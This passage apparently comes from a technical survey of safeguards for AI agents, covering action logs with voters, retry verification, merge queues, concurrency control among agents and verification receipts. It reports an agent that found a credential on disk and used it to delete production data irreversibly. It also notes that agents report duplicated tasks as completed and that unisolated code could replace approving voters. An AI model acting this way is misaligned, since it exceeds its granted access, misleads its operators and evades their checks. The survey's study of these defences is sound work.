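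In Railway's account, Abdelwahab explains that the company already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but a deletion through its API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. The agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used the API.

Cordon might have stopped this, because it blocks network access from commands by default. If a task needs the network, Cordon sends the traffic through a proxy that permits only listed hosts and records the requests. But a team that uses Railway would probably have to list it, and a running command could then send a deletion that takes effect before validation. To prevent that, the team would have to keep the deletion credential away from the agent and offer deletion only as a separate tool whose requests wait in the queue.

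Railway changed its service so that every deletion can now be undone for 48 hours, however the request arrives. This protects customers who have no gate, provided someone notices the deletion in time.

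## Recording votes before an action runs, and recovering from unknown outcomes: LogAct

Many agent actions run directly on live services, so their effects can't be held back in a private copy. If the software crashes partway through such an action, its owners may not know what the agent was doing or how far it got. LogAct, a design from Meta, therefore writes every intended action and the verdict on it to a durable log before the action runs. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from databases, which log a description of each change before making it so that they can finish or undo the change after a crash. A database can undo its own operations, but an agent may run any program it has just written, so LogAct relies on a language model to work out how to recover.

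### One deletion, from intention to result

Programs can add entries to the log but can't change or remove them. Four components share the work:

- The Driver asks the language model for the next action and records it as an intention.
- Voters judge the intention and record their votes.
- The Decider combines the votes under a quorum rule and records a commit or an abort.
- The Executor waits for a commit, runs the action and records the result.

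A commit entry in this log only gives permission. The shared state changes when the Executor acts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete temporary export files that are more than a week old, and both a rule-based voter and a model voter must approve. Leaving out the model's own messages, the log might look like this:

```
41  intention   delete all *.tmp files in /exports
42  vote        rules: approve (*.tmp files may be deleted)
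43  vote        model: reject (includes files from this week)
44  abort
45  intention   delete *.tmp files in /exports older than 7 days
46  vote        rules: approve
47  vote        model: approve
48  commit
49  result      212 files deleted
```

The rules cover which files the agent may delete. The model voter can also compare the action with the user's request, which is in the same log. In the published design, the Driver reads aborts but not votes, so a designer who wants the agent to repair a rejected action should copy the voter's reason into the abort entry.

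The Executor runs code that a language model wrote, so LogAct isolates it from the Voters and the Decider. The Executor can add results to the log but not votes or commits. If the Voters wrongly approve a harmful action, that action can still damage anything the Executor can access. Without the isolation, the action could also replace the Voters with programs that approve every later action.

As in the database races, the environment can change between the check and the write, so Voters can't safely rely on what they read from it. They can instead confirm that the proposal contains its own atomic check. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' example, a number must not fall below zero, so an action should subtract from it only if the number is still large enough.

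### How the quorum rule changes the errors

An administrator sets the quorum rule by adding a policy entry to the log, so every component switches to the new rule at the same point in the log. The Decider can commit without any votes or follow the first vote it receives. It can also combine the votes of a rule-based voter and a model voter, requiring approval from both (AND) or from at least one (OR).

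Let a₁ and a₂ be the two voters' false-approval rates, and b₁ and b₂ their false-rejection rates. If their errors are independent, then

```
AND:  false approvals  = a₁ × a₂
      false rejections = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

OR:   false approvals  = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)
      false rejections = b₁ × b₂
```

Suppose a strict rule-based voter approves 5% of wrong actions and rejects 40% of right ones, while a model voter approves 10% of wrong actions and rejects 10% of right ones. Suppose also that the rule-based voter always answers first, since a program is usually faster than a model. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposed actions, of which 200 are wrong.

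| Quorum rule | False approvals | False rejections | Wrong actions run | Right actions run | Wrong share of actions run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote needed | 100% | 0% | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| First vote decides | 5% | 40% | 10 | 480 | 2.0% |
| AND | 0.5% | 46% | 1 | 432 | 0.2% |
| OR | 14.5% | 4% | 29 | 768 | 3.6% |

The figures in the table assume that the two voters make errors independently, and the VP-CONTROL experiments showed how badly that assumption can fail. If the model voter approved every wrong action that the rules approved, AND would let through 5% of wrong actions, ten times the figure in the table. If the rules rejected every right action that the model rejected, OR would reject 10% of right actions instead of 4%.

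In the test by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the model voter read the rule-based vote before giving its own, so the two were not independent. Balakrishnan and colleagues prompted the model to act as an override, combined the votes with OR, and called the model only when the rules rejected an action. This saves model calls, but the model can never stop an action that the rules approve. OR is therefore better suited to rules that block too much, and AND to rules that let bad actions through.

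### The cost in completed work

The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in some of the material an agent reads. The voters blocked every harmful action those instructions led to. The table shows how the agent, which used a 2024 model, did on tasks without an attack.

| Voters | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Rules alone | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
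| Rules OR model | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

The rules alone reduced the share of tasks completed by 32 percentage points, and adding the model voter recovered 29 of them. Wrongly rejecting a fairly small share of actions could cause a loss this large. If every task took five actions and failed after any rejection, wrongly rejecting 9.5% of actions would reduce completed tasks from 81.4% to about 49.5%.

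A model wrote the rules after examining the same agent's runs on this benchmark, which weakens the evidence on blocking. Unfamiliar tasks would be a harder test. A newer model completed 91.8% of the tasks without voters, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

Balakrishnan and colleagues offer firm guarantees only for well-defined properties that conventional methods, such as rules or program analysis, can check. They do not claim that a model voter will always catch an unsafe action or that model-led recovery will always restore a clean state, because a model has too many possible inputs and outputs to test thoroughly.

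### What the log establishes after a crash

The last entry about an action determines what a recovering agent can assume.

| Last entry | What the agent can assume | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or vote | The Executor had no permission to start | Finish the vote or drop the action |
| Commit | The action may not have started, may have run partly, or may have finished | Inspect the environment |
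| Result | The action ended, with the recorded outcome | Continue from there |

The outcome of a committed action can be uncertain because running the action and recording its result are separate operations. *L3M* (2026) describes another log-based agent system with the same limit. A LogAct agent normally has at most one unfinished intention, so a crash leaves at most one action whose outcome is unknown.

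*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that also records whether it began sending the request. If it can certify that sending never started, it drops the action. Otherwise it treats the outcome as unknown. The software in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) labels such a call "outcome unknown, check before repeating". After a crash, it also gives this label to calls that never started, which causes an unnecessary check but avoids a duplicate. Its tests covered killed processes. Log entries were handed to the operating system but not forced onto the disk, so a power failure could still lose the latest ones.

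When LogAct's Executor restarts, it adds a special result entry instead of repeating the last action. The Driver passes this entry to the language model, which proposes ways to inspect the environment and then either continues the work or compensates for what has already happened. The Voters vote on all these proposals too. The operator also has to cut off the old Executor, because it may only have lost its network connection and could still be running.

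Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to the model's analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again. This is a good reason to have the recovering agent look for the cause before it continues.

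### The checksum recovery

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a task that computes a checksum, a short code derived from file contents, for each of 2,000 folders. The task usually took one to two minutes. They repeated it until a run exceeded a three-minute limit, which happened on the eighth, and then stopped the agent. They gave a second agent the first agent's logged intentions and told it to redo the last one, without repeating finished work if possible, and to fix any obvious cause of the delay.

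| Recovery agent's intention | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| Count the lines in the output file | 1,184 folders done |
| List the folders and compare | 816 remaining |
| Write a faster function and try it on one folder | A checksum |
| Process the remaining folders | 816 processed in 0.36 seconds |
| Read the output file | 2,001 lines |

The whole recovery took 46 seconds. The first worker's program had listed and sorted every file at every depth, which was slow on a network drive. The second agent replaced that step.

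This is one run of a task that is easy to recover, because each finished folder had left a line in the output file and computing a checksum twice does no harm. The quorum rule required no votes, so the run did not test whether voters would catch a bad recovery step.

The result may also contain an error that the last step could not detect. If the faster function read only the top level of each folder, its 816 checksums would cover different files from the first 1,184, but the number of lines would be the same. Recomputing a few finished folders with the new function would have shown whether the checksums matched, but the reported log has no such comparison.

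### Checking the resulting state before a retry

LogAct lets a model decide what to inspect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* puts a fixed check in a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. The wrapper handles timeouts after a request is sent, changes that take time to become visible, partial updates, and conflicts with other writers.

For each action, a developer writes a postcondition, which is what must be true if the action worked. For adding an invoice, it is

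```
the row exists
AND its invoice number matches the request
AND its amount matches the request
```

If the check looked only for a row, it would accept one with a missing amount. After a clear success or failure, the wrapper reports the outcome. After an ambiguous response, it waits, reads the current state and gets one of three answers:

- True means the action worked, so the wrapper reports success and sends nothing more.
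- False means the effect is absent, so the wrapper sends the request again with the same identifier.
- Unknown means the evidence is inconclusive, so the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a limit.

The check comes too late to stop a bad first action, but it gates the retry. The retry is a new proposal, and the wrapper accepts it only if the first action's effect appears to be missing.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested the wrapper in a simulation with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. At the highest level, the chance of a timeout was 35% and the chance of delayed visibility 25%.

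| Task and fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without | Runs with duplicates, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
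| Record invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The invoice results show why a correct final state is not enough. At the highest fault level, the agent without the wrapper succeeded in 96% of runs but produced duplicates in 76%.

The comparison favours the wrapper because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out identifiers. The test therefore measures the harm done by blind retries, not how an ordinary agent would behave. The paper's text describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in all six settings, but its table supports this in only four.

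A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. The agent that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. The full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%, while a version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but there is no sign that retrying helped.

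The published algorithm also lacks a final check. With the limit of one retry used in the tests, it sends the retry and then returns failure without reading the response. The program Mansoor and colleagues ran may differ, but anyone copying the algorithm should add the check.

### When the first request is still on its way

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested a version of this wrapper with newer models and found almost no gain for the strongest ones. It measured how often an agent finished the task without repeating any action. With the wrapper, that rate went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for a weaker model, mai-code-1.1-flash.

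Strong models gain little because they already check before retrying. In the same study, six frontier models produced duplicates in 0.5% of cases where the action had finished and only the response was lost, but in 56% of cases where the first request was still in progress. Like the agent that posted twice on LinkedIn, they checked before the first request had taken effect.

No amount of checking can fully solve this problem. Suppose a request times out, and it either was lost or will take effect in ten minutes. Until then, the agent sees the same state in both cases. If the agent must always complete the task within five minutes when a request is lost, it has to resend the request within that time. It will then also resend a request that is only late, creating a duplicate.

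Waiting before checking works if the service has a short, known limit on delays. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking let a wrapper finish without duplicates in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for up to an hour raised the figure only to 84%, and the average task took 50 minutes.

*RetryBench* sets a stricter rule for a retry that has no valid identifier to prevent duplicates, requiring evidence that the original request has ended and had no effect. A plain "not found" does not show that the request has ended, so the wrapper's check should usually return unknown in that case, not false.

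A check that can't see pending requests can make agents less careful. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, frontier models duplicated about 30% of writes they could look up afterwards but that had no protection against repeats. The rate was 13% for writes they couldn't look up, because they usually asked a human operator instead. A more elaborate wrapper had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol by stating that it would verify any retry. When requests were late, the model asked the operator in 3% of cases instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

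In 90% of the runs without a wrapper that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an operator has to find duplicates by counting the effects the service recorded.

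## Several agents changing the same state

Suppose an online shop's code stores prices in dollars. One agent changes the code to store them in cents and updates every place that uses a price. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a $5 voucher that subtracts 5 from the stored price. Each pull request passes its tests because each is correct on the version of the main branch it started from. Once both are merged, the voucher takes off only 5 cents. If the two changes are in different files, the version control software reports no conflict.

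Write s for the main branch and o₁ and o₂ for the two changes. The tests covered two programs, but customers use a third:

```
tested:  apply(s, o₁)   and   apply(s, o₂)
in use:  apply(apply(s, o₁), o₂)
```

### Testing the combined program in a merge queue

A merge queue tests the code that results from combining changes before anyone uses it. It takes pull requests in order, applies each one to the latest main branch, including everything it has already accepted, and runs the tests on the result. If the tests pass, it merges the pull request.

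In the shop, the queue merges the change to cents and then applies the voucher change on top of it. A test that buys a $20 item and expects to pay $15 fails, because the checkout charges $19.95. But a test that only calls the voucher function with 20 and expects 15 still passes. If the project has only the second test, the queue merges both changes.

Taking pull requests one at a time has other drawbacks. If one change alters a function and another updates the code that calls it, each may fail when tested alone, in which case the queue rejects both. If one change conflicts with two others, accepting it first means losing two good changes to keep one.

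In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can manage such a queue better. They wrote 581 pull requests for snapshots of 18 real projects, 32 or 33 for each, and built in conflicts, dependencies, duplicates and groups that work only as a whole. The public tests miss 12% to 42% of these relations, depending on the project. To find out which combinations were safe, the researchers ran every combination within each group of related pull requests.

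The agent reads the changes and proposes lists of pull requests to merge, in order. Each list is merged if it passes the public tests, and the hidden relations affect only the score. If the largest safe selection from a group has four pull requests, safely merging two of them scores 50%, while any unsafe merge in that group reduces the group's score to zero. The whole-queue score is stricter, because one unsafe merge anywhere in the queue reduces it to zero.

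| Method | Score on related groups | Whole-queue score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.9% | 2.0% |
| Merge queue that retries rejected changes | 53.1% | 0% |
| Simple merge queue | 47.8% | 0% |
| Merging nothing | 19.0% | 0% |

Merging nothing scored 19% because some groups contain only changes that should be rejected. The other three models scored below the retrying queue. On groups with a relation that the public tests miss, the simple queue scored 5.4% and GPT-5.4, the best model, scored 32.4%.

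Across all six models, agents merged something unsafe in 226 of 324 runs (70%) and merged nothing in 59. Only 27 runs produced a safe, non-empty result, and eight of those results were the best possible. The agents seem to struggle mainly with finding the relations. They identified 35% to 58% of them, weighted by importance, and almost always respected the ones they had recorded. When Xiong and colleagues supplied the correct relations, the models' scores on related groups rose to between 77.5% and 99.1%.

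Because Xiong and colleagues designed the conflicts, the 70% figure doesn't estimate how often real queues go wrong. But it does show that an agent's plan can't replace testing the combined program. An agent may still help choose the order and point out possible conflicts, which the team can then write tests for.

### Stale reads and lost updates

Code changes can wait on a branch until the tests finish. Agents that share a database or a common memory often act on live records instead. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives an example with agents that plan a trip:

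1. The flight agent reads a trip date of 14 June.
2. While its model drafts the booking, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent.
3. The flight agent books a flight for 14 June.

The flight agent has made a stale read, so its copy of the trip record still has the old date. If the agent adds the flight to this copy and saves the whole copy, it changes the record's date back to 14 June. This is a lost update, in which one write erases another without causing an error. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's regression test.

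Khan's detector flags a stale read when agent i reads an item, agent j then writes a different value to it, and i commits afterwards:

```
i reads  <  j writes  <  i commits
value i read ≠ value j wrote
```

Flagged mismatches do not always change the agent's decision. Khan found that the share that did ranged from 0% for an agent whose work was independent of the changed item to 100% for an agent that was assessing it.

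Khan then tested ways of preventing stale reads in three workloads. Without protection, stale reads occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, although Khan had designed the workloads to produce the two extremes. Khan confirmed with machine-checked proofs that locks and full validation before each commit each rule out stale reads. A third version skipped validation for operations that wrote nothing and left stale reads in 3% of sessions on one workload.

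In these tests, validation added about 8% to token use on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A related error occurs when one agent builds on a result that another agent later withdraws. Khan's remedy tracks which work depends on each result and aborts that work if the result is withdrawn. In 120 live sessions where a supervising agent retracted a plan, no work based on the retracted plan survived. In a simulation designed to trigger the error in every run, it occurred in all 1,000 runs without tracking and in none with it. These tests confirm that the remedy works, but they don't measure how often agents withdraw results.

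### Why long tasks make locks and restarts expensive

An agent's task can last minutes and may involve searching a whole repository or listing everything on a server. Under two-phase locking, a standard database method, an agent locks every item it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes, so other agents may wait for minutes. Optimistic concurrency control avoids the waiting by checking for conflicts only when an agent finishes, but the agent loses all its work if another agent has changed data it read.

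A simple model shows how much wide reading matters. Suppose a system has n items, an agent reads r of them, and other agents change m items at random while it works. Then

```
chance of a conflict = 1 − (1 − r/n)^m
average attempts     = 1 / (1 − chance of a conflict)
```

With 200 items and three changes, an agent that reads two items has a 3% chance of a conflict and needs 1.03 attempts on average. An agent that reads 100 items has an 87.5% chance and needs eight. The overhead of validation can therefore be as low as Khan found or very high, depending on how many items the agents read and how often the data changes.

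Live systems add another difficulty because agents may have no private copy to work on. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs packaged programs called images. Agent A has to find and repair every service that runs a faulty image. Agent B has to prepare a canary for a service called geo. A canary is a trial copy that will later receive a small share of live traffic.

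Agent A lists the services and finds three to repair, including geo. Agent B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one, and creates the canary from it. A then repairs its three services. Both agents report success, but the canary has the faulty image.

Running the agents one after the other would have prevented this in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. Giving each agent its own items to change would not have helped, because the error came from what B read. A changed only existing services and B created only a new one, so their changes were already separate.

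### How CoAgent lets agents repair their own plans

CoAgent relies on the language model's ability to judge whether a change affects its plan and to redo only the steps that depend on it. The method works as follows, where "earlier" and "later" refer to an order that CoAgent fixes in advance, not to clock time:

1. Before work starts, CoAgent gives each agent a place in the order.
2. Agents act only through tools that declare which items they read and change. Each tool with a reversible effect also has a routine to undo it.
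3. When an agent reads an item, it gets the value left by earlier agents and itself. CoAgent hides changes by later agents.
4. Writes take effect at once. If a later agent has already changed an item when an earlier agent writes to it, CoAgent undoes the later change, applies the earlier one, and then puts the later one back. It can skip this if the later change overwrites the item completely.
5. If an earlier agent changes something a later agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent before its next step. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs the affected actions.
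6. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until all earlier agents have committed.
7. The run ends when no agent has anything left to write or a notification to deal with.

The fixed order prevents endless repairs. Suppose x and y both start at 16. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Both read 16 and write 8. If each responds to the other's change, both write 4, then 2, and so on. If A comes first in the order, only B is notified of the other's change. B sees that x is now 8 and sets y to 4, the same result as if A had finished before B started.

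In the canary task, A comes first. When A repairs geo, CoAgent notifies B, which changes the canary's image with one command and keeps the rest of its work.

### CoAgent's results on ten conflicting pairs

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks from WorkBench and five server tasks from AIOpsLab, and wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran every pair ten times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and counted a run as correct if its result matched that of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

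| Method | Canary task, one run | Average speed, ten pairs | Average token cost, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s, correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | about 1.5 | close to 1.0 |
| Locks | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04 | substantially higher |
| Validation and restart | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Without coordination, 13% of runs were correct. CoAgent's share of correct runs was about 5 percentage points lower than that of running one agent at a time. In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

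In the canary run with locks, each agent held a lock that the other needed. The software broke the deadlock by restarting B, which removed any gain in speed. Deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per run on average. With validation, B lost about 32 seconds of work. But every pair contained a deliberate conflict, so ordinary workloads would probably cause fewer restarts. An agent restarted after a deadlock began with an empty context. Telling restarted agents what had changed might have reduced the overhead of locks and validation, but Lyu and colleagues did not test that.

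Unlike a verification gate, CoAgent lets most writes take effect before they are checked against the other agents' work. Until the repairs are finished, a program outside CoAgent can read a wrong value and act on it. Lyu and colleagues' proof that the final result matches the fixed order assumes that every tool declares its effects correctly and every notified agent makes the right repair. Each agent decides whether a change affects its own plan, and no separate check catches a wrong decision.

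The method also depends on tools that can undo their effects. In a separate test, a second agent built such tools while one worker at a time handled 71 server tasks. It built 25 tools, 12 of which changed the system, and found a way to undo each of those 12. With these tools, the worker solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that typed ordinary commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools' guidance on what to inspect, so it isn't evidence about conflicts between agents.

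### Atomix: waiting until earlier work has finished

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on when an effect may become final. It uses the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. Like Cordon, it holds back the email until the commit. It can also hold back changes that are easy to delay, such as writes to local files.

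Each transaction covers a group of actions that should succeed or fail together and has a number that fixes its place in the order. It then goes through these steps:

1. While the agent works, Atomix records every resource the transaction reads or changes.
2. When all its tool calls have returned, the software that coordinates the agents seals the transaction. If a sealed transaction tries to add another read or effect, Atomix aborts it.
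3. The transaction waits until no earlier transaction can still affect any of its resources.
4. Atomix checks whether anything the transaction read has changed. If so, it aborts the transaction and tries again with current data.
5. Atomix runs any further checks the operator has added and then releases the effects it has held back.

Sealing has to come before the wait, because Atomix can't tell which other transactions matter while the list of resources is still growing. To track progress, it keeps a number for each resource r, called its frontier. A frontier of e means that every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only if

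```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)   for every resource r that T read or changed
```

Suppose transaction 5 is cancelling a customer's order while transaction 7 changes the delivery address on the same order and prepares an email to confirm the change. Transaction 7 finishes its work first, but the order's frontier is still at 5, so Atomix holds the email. When transaction 5 commits, the frontier moves to 7. Atomix then finds that the order has changed since transaction 7 read it, discards the email and retries, and the agent now sees that the order is cancelled. If the email had gone out as soon as transaction 7 was ready, the customer would have received confirmation of a new delivery address for a cancelled order. Transactions on other orders don't have to wait, because each order has its own frontier.

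Mohammadi and colleagues tested a similar conflict by having four agents try to cancel or modify the same order, with a simulated planning delay.

| Method | Violations per run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.97 | 0 ms |
| Lock during each tool call | 4.91 | 0 ms |
| Lock for the whole task | 0 | 112 ms |
| Validation and retry | 0 | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms |

Locking each call hardly helped, because the agent released the lock between reading the order and changing it. When GPT-4o-mini did the planning, unprotected runs had three violations with four agents and seven with eight, as expected if every agent after the first acts on an outdated reading.

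In this test, validation and retry was as safe and as fast as Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues count its rejected commits as a disadvantage, but Atomix also aborts and retries when a reading is out of date. When they removed Atomix's separate frontiers, the results stayed correct but agents waited 113 milliseconds on average. So in this test, the check for outdated readings made Atomix safe, and the frontiers made it faster.

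Holding back irreversible actions had a clearer benefit. In 500 attempts to send an email that should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. A system that relied on compensation sent 400, and one that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work sent 200. Atomix also delivered all 500 valid emails. Two other methods sent no invalid emails either, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails, so its protection depends on correct descriptions of the tools.

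To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail on retail tasks from τ-bench. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 53% for checkpoint and replay and at most 7% for the other methods. The difference between the top two could be due to chance. When the researchers combined conflicts, failures and irreversible messages in one test, Atomix had the highest share of clean runs, but its lead over three other methods was not statistically significant.

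The prototype runs in a single process, so these results don't cover agents spread over several machines. An agent that hangs also delays later transactions on its resources until the coordinating software stops waiting for it.

### Rules that no single agent can check

Proposals that are each correct can still break a rule about their total. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each proposes to spend 6, both proposals are within the budget when the agents check them separately, but the total is 12. Heng uses the term "global coherence" for the requirement that locally correct pieces also fit together.

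Heng tested this with teams of three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, with a shared limit of 20 commands. All five baseline teams exceeded the limit, running 57 to 72 commands. Showing the agents the current count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When the software refused the 21st command, every team stopped at 20 and made no less progress on the task. Separate quotas of 14 commands for the executor and six for the verifier also kept all five teams within the limit. In an earlier trial, the gate counted a different quantity from the one being scored, and the gate made no difference.

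Heng's verify operator, which can accept, repair or reject a proposal, works from the gate's record of the state rather than the state itself. The gate can safely accept only actions that are valid in every situation consistent with that record. For example, if the gate records only whether any commands are left, it can't distinguish one remaining command from ten. It can safely accept a request for one command but has to refuse a request for five, even when ten remain.

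According to Heng, accepted proposals are valid and the outcome is the same as if the agents had taken turns, provided that:

- the gate's record distinguishes all situations in which different actions are valid
- each proposal lists every shared item that influenced it
- every write gives the changed item a new version number
- the gate checks the rules and versions and makes the change in one atomic step

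Listing every influence is the hardest condition for a language model to meet, because text it read several turns ago can still affect its proposal. The result also applies only to the rules and facts in the gate's model.

Heng tested the version check on telecom tasks from τ²-bench by changing a figure after the agent had read it. Ordinary policy checks let the agent act on the old figure in all ten runs, and the version check stopped it in all ten. In other tasks, Heng undid a change after it was committed, which no check before the write can detect. Agents with only policy checks averaged 0.07 out of 1 because they treated the work as done. Adding a monitor that detected the reversal and notified the agent raised the average to 1.00.

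Comparing the agents' work in pairs can also miss a contradiction. Suppose one agent converts 1 m to 1,000 mm, another converts that to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, and a third converts the result back to metres. Each conversion looks plausible, and the error only becomes clear when the final length, 1.016 m, is compared with the original. Heng shows that pairwise checks are enough when the agents' connections form a tree, as in a chain or a team with one central record, but not when they form a loop.

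In an experiment on 40 tasks, separate agents matched terms between pairs of vocabularies. In nine tasks, their combined links implied that two different terms in the same vocabulary meant the same thing. A pairwise check found none of these conflicts, while a check of the whole network found all nine. The software then sent each conflict to every agent involved, and each agent dropped its own link. The agents removed 47 links in total, although removing one well-chosen link per conflict would have been enough. The average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

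## Outputs that cannot be verified: halting, deferring and asking a person

In Heng's vocabulary experiment, the agents could not tell which of the conflicting links was wrong, so they deleted all of them, including correct ones. Designers have a similar problem whenever a check neither supports nor refutes a proposal. Blocking every such proposal delays good work, and accepting them all lets unverified changes into shared state. The right response depends on why the check was inconclusive and whether the action is reversible.

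### One claim, four situations

Suppose a purchasing agent wants to order a laptop charger and claims that it supplies 100 watts and will last five years. Before releasing the order, the gate looks up the model in the manufacturer's data sheets. The claim can fail to pass for four reasons:

- The claim is false, because the data sheet lists 65 watts.
- Evidence is missing, because this model has no data sheet or two data sheets disagree.
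- The checker failed. The lookup timed out, so the gate has learned nothing about the charger.
- No usable test exists. The data sheet confirms 100 watts, but the model is new and nobody can establish in advance that it will last five years.

| Situation | The shop allows free cancellation until tomorrow | The sale is final |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | Reject the order and tell the agent the listed wattage | The same |
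| Evidence is missing | Place the order provisionally and cancel it tomorrow unless evidence arrives | Defer until the supplier or someone with the charger confirms the wattage |
| Checker failed | Retry the check; if it keeps failing, order provisionally | Retry, try another checker, then defer |
| No usable test | Ask for something checkable, such as a five-year warranty, or have a person decide whether to accept the risk | The same |

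A provisional order needs a default for when nobody finishes the check. If the default is to keep the order, the gate has become fail-open. Other agents also need to see that the order is provisional, or one of them might sell the old charger. Free cancellation doesn't help with the five-year claim, because the right to cancel ends long before the evidence could arrive.

### A proposed format for recording the outcome

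*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes a common format for recording such outcomes. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Version 03 is dated 1 October 2026 and expires on 4 April 2027. The IETF has not adopted the draft, and Krausz intends it to be informational, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it.

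In the proposal, a verifier checks the factual claim behind an action and issues a receipt, a signed record with one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Charger example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The evidence supports the claim | The data sheet lists 100 watts |
| Contradicted | The evidence is inconsistent with the claim | The data sheet lists 65 watts |
| Indeterminate | The check ran but did not settle the claim, because sources disagree or there was no signal | Two data sheets disagree, or a search finds none |
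| Not evaluated | No check took place | The lookup timed out before it read anything |

If the verifier's own tools failed, the receipt must also give "instrument failure" as the reason. Krausz shows why with a real case in which a directory service queried a server so often that it received 3,008 refusals over 19 days for sending too many requests. Someone else queried the same address once a day over the same period and received none. The directory service's own behaviour caused the refusals, so they were not evidence of a fault in the server.

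The format has no separate verdict for claims that nobody can test. The five-year claim would probably be marked indeterminate or not evaluated, and the buyer could not tell from that verdict whether to wait for evidence or change the claim.

A published set of rules, which Krausz calls a mapping, turns the verdict into a decision:

```
act    if the verdict is "verified"
       and confidence is at or above the threshold
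       and the claim withstood adversarial testing
halt   otherwise
```

If nobody has done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to undermine the claim, the decision is to halt, even when the evidence is strong. The decision is also to halt if the receipt is missing, malformed or expired. The receipt contains a hash of the mapping, a short code computed from the mapping's contents, so the issuer can't lower the threshold unnoticed. The buyer's software recomputes the decision from the receipt instead of trusting the issuer's result.

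Krausz acknowledges a gap in the current mapping. The draft requires a halt after an instrument failure, but the mapping, which dates from May 2026, does not use reason codes. If an issuer wrongly marked a claim as verified after its tools had failed, recomputing the decision could still give "act".

The draft also doesn't distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions, or specify who handles a halted case. Without further rules, the gate would stop an order with free cancellation just as it would stop a final sale. A system that uses these receipts therefore needs its own procedure for deferral.

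### When a receipt expires, and what it cannot prove

Three parts of a receipt can go out of date separately. If its signature has expired, the gate must halt. If the verifier's calibration (the tests used to interpret its confidence scores) is old, the buyer should have the claim checked again but may still accept the receipt. If the evidence is stale, the receipt can help someone review a past action but can't support a new one.

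In version 01, from June 2026, Krausz let the issuer declare how long the evidence would remain valid. Version 03 instead measures the evidence's age from the time the issuer retrieved the oldest item. It sets no maximum age, so the buyer has to choose one that suits the evidence, since a product's wattage may stay correct for years but its price can change within minutes. An age limit can't detect a change made a second ago, so a condition stored in a database still needs an atomic check.

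The receipt can include a hash of each source. Someone who has a copy of the source can then confirm that it is the material the verifier judged. But Krausz lists several things this does not prove:

- that the source has stayed the same since
- that the issuer listed everything it consulted
- that it retrieved the material at the stated time
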